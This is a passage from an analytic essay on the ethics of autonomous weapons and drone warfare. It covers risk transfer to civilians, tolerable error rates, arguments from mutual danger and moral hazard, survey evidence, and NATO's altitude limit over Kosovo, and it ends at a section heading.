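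If only lethal risk counts, the principle gives little reason to replace a piloted drone with an autonomous one, since a pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as other office workers. Riesen therefore extends it to psychological and moral risk. People who kill may suffer trauma and guilt, and they may also be to blame for a wrongful death, which he counts as a harm to them. He imagines a strike on three wanted men that would also kill three civilians, and asks whether one commander or a panel of eleven should decide. Even if both are equally likely to decide rightly, he prefers the panel, because each member would carry less blame for a mistake. He compares blame to pain, where it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit each than for one person to feel a hundred. An autonomous weapon would likewise spread the blame among its designers, testers and regulators.

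Spreading blame could also make each person less careful. Riesen accepts this worry about drone pilots, but replies that spreading blame cannot change how a machine behaves. It can still affect the people who decide how certain the machine must be before it fires, or where to release it. People living near the target may be safer if one officer knows that he will have to answer for their deaths.

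### Why a robot can hold its fire

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the main reason to expect a gain for civilians. A soldier who sees a figure in a dark doorway may die if he waits to find out who it is. A robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure who someone is, so its commander can make it wait and risk losing it. Arkin writes in IEEE Spectrum that such machines can "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which armies teach soldiers to do but some find difficult. He adds in *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* that a machine has no inherent right of self-defence. An army can therefore deny a robot the permission most soldiers have to shoot at an apparent threat.

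On Luban's odds, Frank Richards could defensibly throw a grenade into a cellar without first shouting a warning if enough of the cellars held Germans, because shouting endangered him. If an army sent a robot to the cellar door, nobody on its side would be hurt, so the soldiers' safety would be no reason to throw first, even if only one occupied cellar in a hundred held a family.

Arkin also thinks people behave worse in battle than critics of robots assume. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, such as by hitting them or needlessly damaging property. Fewer than half thought that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect (47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines). Violations were more common among troops who had lost a member of their team, so an army that loses robots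 instead of people may also have fewer soldiers seeking revenge.

The survey is good evidence about soldiers but provides no evidence about robots. Arkin admitted in 2010 that several daunting problems remained, including building software that could tell combatants from noncombatants better than people do.

Much of the benefit he describes does not depend on autonomy. A soldier who steers a ground robot from two streets away can also wait. According to a summary on the blog The Other Side of History, Strawser similarly argues that drone pilots have time to study a target because they are in no danger, and that officers and lawyers can oversee their decisions. Autonomy matters more when jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator, as happens in Ukraine. Sháněl (2026), in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, describes the resulting pressure to let machines do more on their own.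 Without the link, waiting helps only if the weapon's own sensors and software can use the extra time to identify the target.

Riesen extends Arkin's argument to non-lethal force. He holds that armies must use non-lethal means when these would achieve the aim without unnecessary risk to soldiers, but trying to disarm or capture an enemy is usually dangerous. A robot could make the attempt without endangering a soldier. He cites John Canning's proposal for a machine that would target weapons rather than the people holding them. A frightened soldier might shoot a shopkeeper who keeps a rifle for protection, but with such a machine the shopkeeper would lose only the rifle. Riesen concludes that armies could reasonably demand more certainty about targets from robots than from soldiers, and tolerate less harm to bystanders.

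The law may support the same conclusion. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that the law judges fighters by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench can often see that an enemy is too badly hurt to fight. A helicopter crew overhead cannot, so it does not have to meet the infantryman's standard. A ground robot with a good camera gives its operator something close to the infantryman's view. By Wood's reasoning, the operator should have to meet the infantryman's standard, even though he may be safer than the helicopter crew.

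### Tolerable failure rates

Even a robot that waits before firing will sometimes kill the wrong person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use these weapons because no one could fairly be held responsible for such a death. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that societies already assign responsibility for machines that occasionally fail.

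They begin with the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires. That level depends on what the bridge is worth, what it costs to strengthen, and who will suffer if it falls. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses, and so is a driver who brings it down by taking a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons. But if the river rises to a height expected once in three hundred years, nobody may be to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would waste resources.

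If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is worse than it should be. Simpson and Müller think armed robots are similar. A government would set a permitted error rate, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robot only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. They suppose, for example, that a permissible robot might attack one noncombatant for every hundred combatants. Nobody would be to blame for the deaths within that rate, although each would still be a tragedy.

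The people who died would never have agreed to the risk, while the army's own soldiers stayed safe. Simpson and Müller compare this with a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, where only Toads have cars and everyone else walks. To decide when such an arrangement is fair, they build on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose among several policies.

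| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise the risk for a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| Share the gain equally | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

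Exposing a minority of one million people to five times the danger for the sake of the others would save more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is objectionable because it makes that minority worse off. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think that robots could have a similar effect, taking the attacker's soldiers out of danger and reducing the danger to the enemy's civilians. Splitting the gain equally would be fairer, but they do not think the technology allows it.

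They therefore require robots to put noncombatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as is technologically feasible. They reject the view that soldiers may make themselves safer by putting the other side's civilians at greater risk, though they note that accepting it would have made the use of robots easier to justify.

A weapon can lower the average risk to civilians while raising the risk to some of them. Wood describes an autonomous anti-tank weapon that might mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. Suppose infantry fighting in a district of 10,000 civilians would give each a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so that ten would be expected to die. With the autonomous weapon, 9,900 of them would face half that risk, but the hundred who drive diggers would face a 1 in 50 risk. Expected deaths would fall from ten to about seven, but the drivers' risk would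 be twenty times as high. Simpson and Müller believe that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it, so the army would have to do more for the drivers than lower the average risk. It could, for example, keep the weapon away from building sites. Wood points out that the law might still permit the weapon's use if destroying the tanks were critical and no other weapon were more discriminating.

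Someone has to measure the error rate. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an article against a ban, argues that critics should rigorously test particular designs, since autonomous weapons are too varied for anyone to know in advance that all of them must break the law. That is fair, but enemies adapt during a war. Simpson and Müller themselves expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage works, and some to use human shields. An error rate measured before the war may therefore understate the real rate within months.

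In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues that commanders who release an unpredictable weapon know that it may go wrong and remain responsible for the risk they impose. He also doubted that a machine could ever judge whether an individual was a combatant. Wood replies that, in wars between uniformed armies, machines can already recognise enemy uniforms and gestures of surrender such as raised hands. Leveringhaus's doubt is stronger in places like Gaza, where fighters may dress like civilians.

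### What can still excuse harm to civilians

An army whose soldiers are safe loses its most familiar reason for fighting in ways that endanger civilians. Mégret (2013) argues in *The Humanitarian Problem with Drones* that the law of war's tolerance of incidental civilian deaths always assumed a trade-off between harm to attackers and harm to enemy civilians. That trade-off disappears when drone operators are completely safe.

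Luban's risk transfer ratio, C/S, gives the same result. C is the risk an attack adds for civilians, and S is the risk it spares soldiers. If a quick method of attack adds one percentage point to civilians' risk and spares soldiers a tenth of a point, the ratio is ten. As S falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, and protecting soldiers no longer justifies any extra risk to civilians.

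Kasher would largely agree, since he usually asks commanders to choose the slower, less harmful method when it is no more dangerous for their soldiers. When robots do the fighting, that method is usually no more dangerous for soldiers. Philosophers who disagree about whether to send a platoon up the stairs can therefore agree that a robot should wait at the top.

This conclusion applies to a choice between two ways of using a machine. It does not apply if waiting endangers soldiers, as when they are pinned down in the street or the robot's operator is within range of enemy artillery. An army that excuses a robot's early shot as force protection should be able to say which soldiers the delay would have endangered.

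When no soldier is at risk, the army risks only equipment, time and the mission by taking more care. Suppose a $30,000 ground robot has found someone in a room who may be a fighter. If it waits to identify him, there is a 20% chance that the enemy will destroy it, an expected loss of $6,000, but waiting also averts a 5% chance of killing a civilian. If the army stands to lose only the robot, a commander who refuses to wait is valuing a civilian life at no more than $120,000 ($6,000 divided by 0.05).

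The same commander may regularly send such a robot through doorways, at the same 20% risk of losing it, to spare a soldier a 1% risk of death. If he does, he values the soldier's life at $600,000 or more, at least five times as much as the civilian's. Kasher and Yadlin might defend valuing the two lives differently, but their reason was that a state must justify every danger it imposes on a soldier, and risking a robot needs no such justification.

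The price of care varies a great deal with the machine and with how much the waiting helps, as these invented cases show.

| Machine | Chance of losing it by waiting | Civilian risk averted | Highest value of a civilian life implied by refusing to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 small drone | 20% | 5% | $8,000 |
| $30,000 ground robot | 20% | 5% | $120,000 |
| $30,000 ground robot | 20% | 0.5% | $1.2 million |
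| $30 million aircraft | 2% | 5% | $12 million |

A commander would find it hard to justify firing early to save a cheap drone. The price of a large aircraft might be a serious reason to fire early, particularly if waiting would do little to protect civilians.

The mission can affect the answer more than the robot's price does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the man in the room is a fighter who will escape during the wait, and a 30% chance that he will kill someone later if he escapes. Waiting then averts a 5% risk to a civilian but creates a 3% risk to somebody else. The net gain is two percentage points, so refusing to wait implies valuing a life at up to $300,000 instead of $120,000. If the chance of escape were 20%, waiting would create a 6% risk, more than it averted, and the commander would be right to act at once. These probabilities are much harder to estimate than the price of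 a robot, so commanders who want to fire early may be tempted to exaggerate them.

### More attacks, scarce machines and the option of not attacking

An army could use the safety it gains to attack more often instead of more carefully, and some arguments for autonomous weapons give it little reason not to. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, for example, appeals to a moral imperative to protect American troops and improve the chances of military success, and an army could do both by firing sooner.

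Suppose an infantry force makes a hundred attacks in a year, which kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 20 in all. Robots cut the average to 0.1, but because no soldiers are at risk, the army now makes three hundred attacks. Thirty civilians die, although the average attack is safer than before. Simpson and Müller's first condition rules this out only if the army measures the risk to civilians over the whole campaign rather than attack by attack.

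Safer fighting might also make governments more willing to go to war. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics understate it, since weapons that killed fewer civilians would remove another reason for restraint. But he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Riesen replies that the objection applies to any technology that makes war safer, and that how much safety encourages war is an empirical question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites studies suggesting that states are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. Even a modest effect could outweigh a large improvement in how carefully each robot fires.

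Scarcity also weakens the argument. Suppose the $30,000 robot is the only one a company has, and soldiers would otherwise have to search the next building at a 3% risk that one of them dies. A 20% chance of losing the robot then adds a 0.6% risk of a soldier's death. The civilian's 5% risk is still more than eight times as large, so the robot should wait. But if the company has ten more buildings to search before a replacement arrives, losing the robot would lead to an expected 0.3 soldier deaths, and the risk created by waiting rises to about 6%. On Luban's ratio, force protection is then a sufficient reason to fire early again. An army can avoid much of this problem by buying more robots, so a shortage it could easily have prevented is a poor excuse for firing early.

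Shortages also affect where the robots go. A commander with three robots for ten buildings will want to send them where his soldiers face the most danger, which may not be where most of the civilians are.

Comparing drone strikes with other kinds of strike may be misleading. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics*, a defence of remotely piloted aircraft, compares them with air strikes and cruise missiles, which is reasonable if the army would otherwise have used one of those. But suppose a wanted man is staying in a village far from any troops. Bombing the house would carry an 8% risk of killing a civilian. The commander considers that excessive, and a raid would be too dangerous for his soldiers, so without a drone he would leave the man alone. A drone strike with a 2% risk looks four times safer than the bomb, but it would expose the villagers to a risk they would not otherwise have faced.

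The strike may still be justified if the man is dangerous enough. But Strawser's principle cannot show that it is, because it covers only which weapon an army should use for an action that is already just. The commander must first decide whether to attack, and with a drone, the risk to his soldiers is no longer a reason to hold back.

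## The case against war without risk to one side

Some critics of drones would object even to a strike that killed only legitimate targets, because only one side could die in it. They usually combine several complaints. They say that it is wrong for soldiers to kill an enemy who cannot harm them, and that the danger soldiers escape falls on civilians instead. They also say that soldiers who face no danger lose the virtues that used to restrain them, and that governments start wars more readily when their own people will not die.

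One of these complaints can apply to a strike when the others do not. A drone strike that kills twenty soldiers in a desert barracks endangers no civilians, but it raises the question of killing without risk to the attacker. When a drone kills a bomb-maker and the family next door, the harm to the family would be the same even if the pilot had been in danger.

### Mutual danger as the licence to kill

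Killing is normally a crime, yet soldiers may kill enemy soldiers. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the American legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that they may do so because each soldier endangers the other and so acts in self-defence. The enemy soldier's guilt cannot be the reason, because he may be a conscript who has done nothing wrong, and he did not decide that his country should go to war. Civilians do not endanger soldiers in this way, so soldiers may not attack them. If one side puts itself out of reach, its soldiers are no longer acting in self-defence and lose their permission to kill. Kahn concludes that war must then become policing, with stricter rules for opening fire and different institutions to control the decision to fire.

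Every good commander tries to endanger the enemy while keeping his own troops safe, but by Kahn's reasoning, a commander who succeeded completely would lose the right to fight.

In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf applies the argument to American wars since 1991. By his count, enemy action killed eight American soldiers in Afghanistan between October 2001 and March 2002, while the United States was overthrowing the Taliban, and 31 in Iraq between the invasion and President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech. He compares these wars to the battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British army with machine guns killed 11,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. He argues that Europeans saw no moral difficulty in this because they did not think the rules of war protected the people they were fighting. Now that the rules cover everyone, he thinks an army that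 kills without risk can no longer justify its killing by those rules. In his view, it must either expose its soldiers to more danger or stop killing, by using non-lethal weapons or making arrests.

Kaempf concedes that no war is perfectly symmetrical, and he leaves open how much asymmetry is too much. Kahn's argument is also hard to reconcile with ordinary military practice, in which a pilot may bomb a barracks full of sleeping men who are no danger to anyone at that moment.

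Neil Renic answers this in *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), according to *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, a review in The Strategy Bridge by Paul Vicars, a fellow at the American Air War College. The sleeping men belong to a force that endangers the pilot's side as a whole. Renic calls this "structural reciprocal risk" and thinks every main account of just killing in war assumes it. A sniper in a safe position is therefore no problem if his comrades are in danger elsewhere. A summary of the book by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH describes its subject as violence by a party that faces almost no physical risk anywhere in the conflict zone. A state comes close to this if it fights a whole campaign with drones and has no troops within the enemy's reach.

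The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff is among those who deny that being safe takes away a soldier's right to kill. A police marksman on a roof may shoot a gunman who is about to shoot a hostage, even if the gunman doesn't know the marksman is there and poses no danger to him. In just war theory, the gunman is liable to attack, meaning that he has lost his usual right not to be attacked, because he threatens the hostage. On this view, the permission to kill in war doesn't depend on mutual danger, even though such danger is common in battle.

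Renic replies that this account also requires a threat, and asks what fighters are liable for if they cannot harm anyone on the stronger side. The question is a strong one when a militia's rifles cannot reach a drone and its members threaten no one else. But men planning to blow up an airliner are liable for the threat they pose to the people on board. In both cases liability depends on whether the target endangers someone, not on whether the killer is safe.

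Kaempf's first remedy reveals the same weakness. If an army posts a company of infantry within the enemy's range so that it may use its drones again, the drones kill the same enemy soldiers as before, and some of the infantry die as well. The enemy soldiers gain only the chance to kill somebody, and it is hard to see why this would make their own deaths less wrong.

Kahn and Kaempf also offer a rationale for the law rather than a description of its rules. Under Additional Protocol I, a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the armed forces, unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. It does not require the attacker to be in danger.

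Vicars accepts part of Renic's conclusion, but for a different reason. He argues that Renic confuses the definition of war with the rules for conducting it. If one-sided killing by drone is not really war, the rules of war remain coherent, and officials are wrong to use them to defend such killing. He notes that members of the Obama administration justified strikes on particular men by the threat each posed to Americans, which looks to him more like international policing than war.

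Treating a drone campaign as policing would give civilians more protection. Police must arrest a suspect if they can, and they may not justify blowing up his house by arguing that the expected deaths next door are proportionate. Kasher and Yadlin set the same limits for retaking a captured kibbutz. A government that attacks people far from any battlefield, because of what each of them has done or plans to do, is relying on the same reasons as a police marksman and ought to meet the same standards. Kahn's conclusion about policing may therefore be sound for some drone campaigns, even though his argument from mutual danger fails.

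The United States did not consistently meet them. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes how the rules changed in Pakistan. Until 2008 the Americans struck there when they had found a named leader, but they then began "signature strikes" on groups of armed men whose behaviour resembled that of militants. Classified assessments of most strikes in 2006–2008 and 2010–2011 listed many of the dead only as "foreign fighters" or "other insurgents", or as members of groups that had not regularly attacked the United States. One American official complained that his colleagues "count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are". A marksman who fired at a man for standing among other armed men would have no defence, and his haste would be harder to excuse because he was in no danger himself.

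### The danger that moves to civilians

The sociologist Martin Shaw built a theory of how Western states fight around risk transfer. In what he calls "risk-transfer war", governments fear that their soldiers' deaths will hurt them at the next election, so they rely on bombing and leave the ground fighting to local allies. Shaw uses the term more broadly than most philosophers do. In Walsh and Schulzke's summary, the danger moves to enemy combatants and local allies as well as to civilians. He argued that civilians die in "small massacres", which are seldom large enough to turn Western publics against the war.

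Shaw's theory explains why an army might keep choosing the method that is more dangerous for civilians without anyone intending them harm. Whether a particular drone strike transfers risk still depends on what the army would have done without the drone. Shaw also includes in his account allies whom philosophers often leave out, such as the Afghan or Iraqi soldiers who hold the ground beneath Western aircraft.

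Other critics expect the danger to reach civilians in the country that uses the drones. The philosopher Suzy Killmister argued that remote weapons would leave enemies with no soldiers to attack and so push them towards terrorism. Kahn likewise thought American military superiority helped create the conditions for terrorism. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whose *A Theory of the Drone* is the best-known polemic against these weapons, wrote that "[e]ven if the soldiers are beyond reach, civilians are not".

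Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, reaches a similar prediction from bargaining theory, which treats war as a way of finding out which side will give in. Fighting reveals each side's resolve because it hurts. Losing machines hurts much less than losing soldiers, so a battle between robots may show which army is stronger but reveal less about which country is more determined to win. To force a concession, one side or the other will have to inflict pain that matters, and Gartzke expects this to increase the temptation to target civilians. His argument applies to both sides, including an army with plenty of robots of its own.

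These predictions are hard to test because governments send drones after groups that already attack civilians, a point Vicars makes against Renic. Terrorist attacks on countries that use drones are therefore not enough to confirm them. Better evidence would show the same group attacking soldiers where it could reach them and switching to civilians where it faced only drones. The switch would come after the soldiers had left, at a time when similar groups elsewhere were not switching.

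Al Qaeda's history fits the prediction poorly. It bombed the American warship USS *Cole* in 2000 and attacked New York and Washington in 2001, before the United States had carried out any drone strikes. In 2010 Faisal Shahzad tried to explode a car bomb in Times Square and told the court that he was responding to American attacks, including drone strikes. His statement is evidence that drones can provoke an attack, but only weak evidence that he chose civilians because soldiers were out of reach, since tens of thousands of American troops were in Afghanistan at the time. Kahn could answer that these troops were so well protected that they were poor targets, but then his argument would be about military superiority in general and have little to do with drones.

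The systematic evidence comes from Pakistan. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that drone strikes killing militants were followed by more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. Gartzke and Walsh argue that militants escape the drones by moving to cities, where they don't know the ground and the government is stronger, so they turn to easier targets. According to openDemocracy's *Learning lessons 11 years of drones in Pakistan*, Paul Gill of University College London studied strikes and attacks there between 2004 and 2013 by the month, week and day. He also found that reprisals after a drone strike were disproportionately likely to target civilians.

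These findings support the idea that drones can move danger onto civilians. But the victims were Pakistanis, and Killmister's prediction concerns the public of the country that sends the drones. The harm in Pakistan is arguably worse than what Killmister predicted, since people in Karachi or Lahore had no vote on the American campaign and did not benefit from keeping American soldiers safe.

Anger over civilian deaths seems to explain less than many critics suppose. The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed people in Pakistan for a 2018 article and found no evidence that drone strikes had a significant effect on militant recruitment, locally or nationally. Shah's finding is compatible with Gartzke and Walsh's, because a group can change its targets without gaining recruits.

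Even without terrorism, remote warfare can also endanger civilians at home. A drone pilot on duty in Nevada is a lawful target for an enemy at war with the United States, and so is his base. If he lives in a suburb, an enemy who pursued him there would endanger his neighbours. An army that wants to keep soldiers and civilians apart, as it demands of its enemies, has a reason to consider where it puts its control rooms.

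### Whether safety makes soldiers careless

The objection that fighting without risk lacks virtue is older than drones. Kaempf cites the historian Victor Davis Hanson's remark that Greek infantrymen despised archers and javelin throwers, who could kill from a distance at little risk. Christian Enemark, a scholar of military ethics, asks whether drone operators can still count as warriors in a "post-heroic" age, when their work requires no physical courage.

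Courage matters to soldiers' self-respect, and perhaps to how the enemy sees them, but a brave soldier may still treat civilians badly. Restraint is the virtue that protects civilians. Chamayou comes closer to this concern when he asks whether people who can kill without being killed will "resist the temptation to commit injustice". Renic adds that one-sided killing encourages the stronger side to see the weaker as less than human, citing American policy, officials' remarks and the experience of an airman from a drone unit. Vicars finds this insufficient. He says that all killing in war dulls sympathy somewhat, and that Renic would have to show that this affects drone crews more than other soldiers.

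Danger does not reliably teach restraint either: in the Iraq survey that Arkin cites, troops who had lost a comrade behaved worse.

Research on the mental health of drone crews suggests that they do not experience killing from a distance as a video game. Air Force psychologists led by Wayne Chappelle reported in 2014 that about 4% of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10% to 18% of military personnel returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who studied the health records of American pilots, found in 2013 that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments.

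These figures are weak evidence of how carefully crews choose their targets, and what crews do is more useful evidence. A crew member may suffer because he cares about the people he watches, or because of the long hours and night shifts that drone crews often work. A crew that felt nothing might still be careful out of professional pride.

In February 2010 American helicopters fired on three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada had been following the convoy for hours. The American command's investigation criticised the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, which had encouraged the ground commander to believe that the vehicles carried fighters. The crew had the time and safety that were supposed to be the advantages of remote warfare, but they still saw what they expected to see. Despite their distance from the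 danger, they also remained loyal to a team of American soldiers a few miles from the convoy, whom they were trying to protect.

This case shows that safety alone is not enough to make crews as patient as Strawser and Arkin expect. One case cannot show that safe crews are more careless than crews at risk, since frightened soldiers at checkpoints have also shot families.

Renic and the political theorist Elke Schwarz adapt the complaint to autonomous weapons in "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023). They argue that these weapons weaken the moral agency of those who do the killing and encourage people to value their targets less. Defenders of the weapons say that machines will kill without rage or panic, but Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and unemotional.

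Walzer retells an incident in *Just and Unjust Wars* that shows the restraint that might be lost. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. He did not fire, because he no longer saw the man as a fascist but as a fellow creature. The law allowed the shot, so an autonomous weapon that followed the law perfectly would have taken it, though a drone operator with a good camera might have held back as Orwell did.

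Such mercy helps enemy soldiers more often than civilians, whom the law already protects. The more serious risk to civilians comes from the people who set a weapon's target profile. They choose a category, such as men carrying long objects near a road, and may never see anyone who fits it. If they become used to thinking of people as categories, they may broaden the profiles, and no soldier at the scene will be able to refuse to fire. Renic and Schwarz make this plausible but do not show how often it happens, and commanders have drawn up careless categories without machines, such as the "free fire zones" of Vietnam.

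### Whether safe wars are easier to start

Heller's worry that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to go to war also applies to drones. The American scholars John Kaag and Sarah Kreps explain it as a case of moral hazard, an insurance term for the way people may take less care of a thing once somebody else will pay for its loss. A government that uses drones gets any benefits of a war, while foreign civilians suffer much of the death and injury, so Kaag and Kreps expect it to fight even when the cause is weak or the chance of success is low. They also fear that voters will stop holding leaders to account for wars in which nobody they know can die.

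Safer weapons might lead a government to stop a massacre that it would otherwise have let happen, so not every war that safety encourages is a bad one. The moral hazard argument is about wars that a government would have been right to avoid. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss, expect drones to make large wars less likely, by avoiding cycles of escalation, and small ones much easier.

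Walsh and Schulzke tested part of this case by surveying Americans. In one experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 adults read a news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The researchers randomly assigned each reader a version in which the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Readers rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack".

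Most people supported the attack whichever version they read. Those who read about paratroopers supported it less than those who read about drones, with an odds ratio of 0.72 after controlling for age, party and other characteristics. If half the readers of the drone story had given the highest rating, about 42% of the readers of the paratrooper story would have done so. The gap was somewhat larger among 1,202 people recruited through an online labour market. Support did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft in either sample, presumably because Americans already thought of their pilots as safe.

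The readers expected many more American casualties with paratroopers than with drones. They did not expect drones to be more successful or to kill fewer civilians, so concern for their own soldiers probably explains the gap. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke asked people to choose between two attacks that differed in several ways. Using ground troops in place of drones reduced support, but a high risk of civilian casualties reduced it more.

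A third experiment tested directly for moral hazard. Participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants, again with drones, aircraft or ground troops. Half were told that the alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and half that they were unlikely to. If drones created a moral hazard, good alternatives should have mattered much less to people who read about drones than to the others. The table shows the published results converted into changes in the odds of stronger support.

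| Planned attack | Readers | Change in odds when the alternatives were good | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 381 | −49% | −24% to −65% |
| Crewed aircraft | 387 | −37% | −8% to −57% |
| Ground troops | 379 | −55% | −33% to −69% |

In the experiment, good alternatives reduced support for drone strikes almost as much as they reduced support for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics have overstated the danger of moral hazard, at least among the public. The estimates have wide ranges, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between drones and ground troops.

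The alternatives in the story, dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in more Iraqi troops, were also an odd choice. Both would have left the fighting to Iraqis, although Walsh and Schulzke call such alternatives peaceful. Readers who preferred them may have been expressing the preference that Shaw describes, for wars in which local allies take the risks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Americans would choose drones over negotiation.

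Later work has weakened the original finding that drones raise support for the use of force. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous to ground troops, so people who read that a president has chosen drones may guess other things about the conflict and react to those as well. In three new experiments, they told people that the weather had decided whether the attack would use drones or ground troops, and support no longer differed between the two. Walsh also co-wrote the earlier study. Most of this research concerns Americans, although Klein and his co-authors have since surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany.

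Keeping soldiers safe may even make the public more demanding about civilian deaths. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people expressed more regret over the same number of civilian deaths when they had been led to expect an accurate weapon. The regret was weaker if the aircraft had a pilot, even one the enemy could not shoot down. People seem readier to excuse civilian deaths when one of their own is even slightly at risk. This suggests that removing the soldier has a political advantage, since it takes away an excuse for those deaths.

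Opinion surveys can answer only part of the question, because governments decide whether to fight. Walsh and Schulzke think that the choice of weapon could be decisive only when the public is closely divided. More than 70% of Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which used ground troops on a large scale, and President Bush kept troops there after the war had become unpopular.

Leaders also act on what they believe about voters, and several studies that Walsh and Schulzke review found that American officials thought the public less tolerant of casualties than it was. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days before his rescue, and the story dominated the news. That August a Predator was shot down over Bosnia, and hardly anyone noticed. A president who remembers both events might well prefer to send a drone, whatever an experiment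 would show about average public opinion.

Secrecy further weakens the accountability that Kaag and Kreps fear losing, which depends on people knowing that their country is at war. The CIA ran much of the drone campaign in Pakistan without official acknowledgement, so the government never had to ask voters to support particular strikes. Members of Congress raised few objections under either Bush or Obama. Gartzke and Walsh conclude that drones encourage the use of force in places where the risk to soldiers would otherwise outweigh the benefits.

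The record in Pakistan supports the critics up to a point. The United States carried out two drone strikes there in 2006, four in 2007, 34 in 2008, after it had loosened its rules, and 119 in 2010. It was not officially at war in Pakistan and had no large force on the ground, and it probably would not have sent infantry or crewed bombers across the border 119 times in 2010. The number of strikes fell to 73 in 2011. In 2012, after civilian deaths had become a political problem in Pakistan, the United States adopted stricter procedures, and the number fell to 48, although American crews were as safe as they had been in 2010.

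## What NATO's altitude limit did in Kosovo

Before drones carried missiles, NATO came close to fighting a war without risk to its own forces, using ordinary crewed aircraft. From 24 March to 10 June 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia to stop Serb forces from killing ethnic Albanians and driving them out of Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Serb air defences shot down two aircraft, and rescuers recovered both pilots. The only allied deaths were those of two American helicopter pilots who crashed while training in Albania (Hebert 2009, *The Balkan Air War*).

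Critics have long said that NATO's altitude limit made pilots safer by putting civilians at greater risk. NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres), and from there a pilot could mistake a farm tractor for an army truck. On 14 April 1999 several pilots made that mistake, killing more than 70 refugees.

### The 15,000-foot floor

The altitude limit was meant to protect pilots from the Serb forces' many anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles, which give almost no warning. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study RAND prepared for the US Air Force, explains that crews can do little against such fire except stay above it. Flying high gave no protection from larger radar-guided missiles. It even made aircraft easier to target, because they could no longer hide behind hills, so crews also relied on jamming and decoys. Lambeth therefore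 objects to commentators who called the bombing "perfectly safe".

NATO did not publish its rules of engagement, and accounts of who set the altitude floor are vague. Phil Haun, an American pilot who flew 28 missions over Kosovo, attributes it to senior air commanders who wanted to limit their crews' exposure (Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*). When pilots later wanted the floor relaxed, they went to Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air war, so he probably had the authority to change it.

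The floor applied to most crewed aircraft on combat missions, but only for part of the war. According to Lambeth, commanders began to relax it in mid-April, when NATO started hunting Serb units inside Kosovo in earnest. Forward air controllers, the pilots who find targets and direct other aircraft to them, could then go down to 5,000 feet to identify a target, and attacking aircraft could dive to 8,000 feet to drop unguided bombs. NATO officials gave Amnesty International a later date, saying that the change came in the second half of the campaign and that some planes flew as low as 6,000 feet (*"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*, 2000). Short linked the change to the attack of 14 April.

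### The convoy near Djakovica

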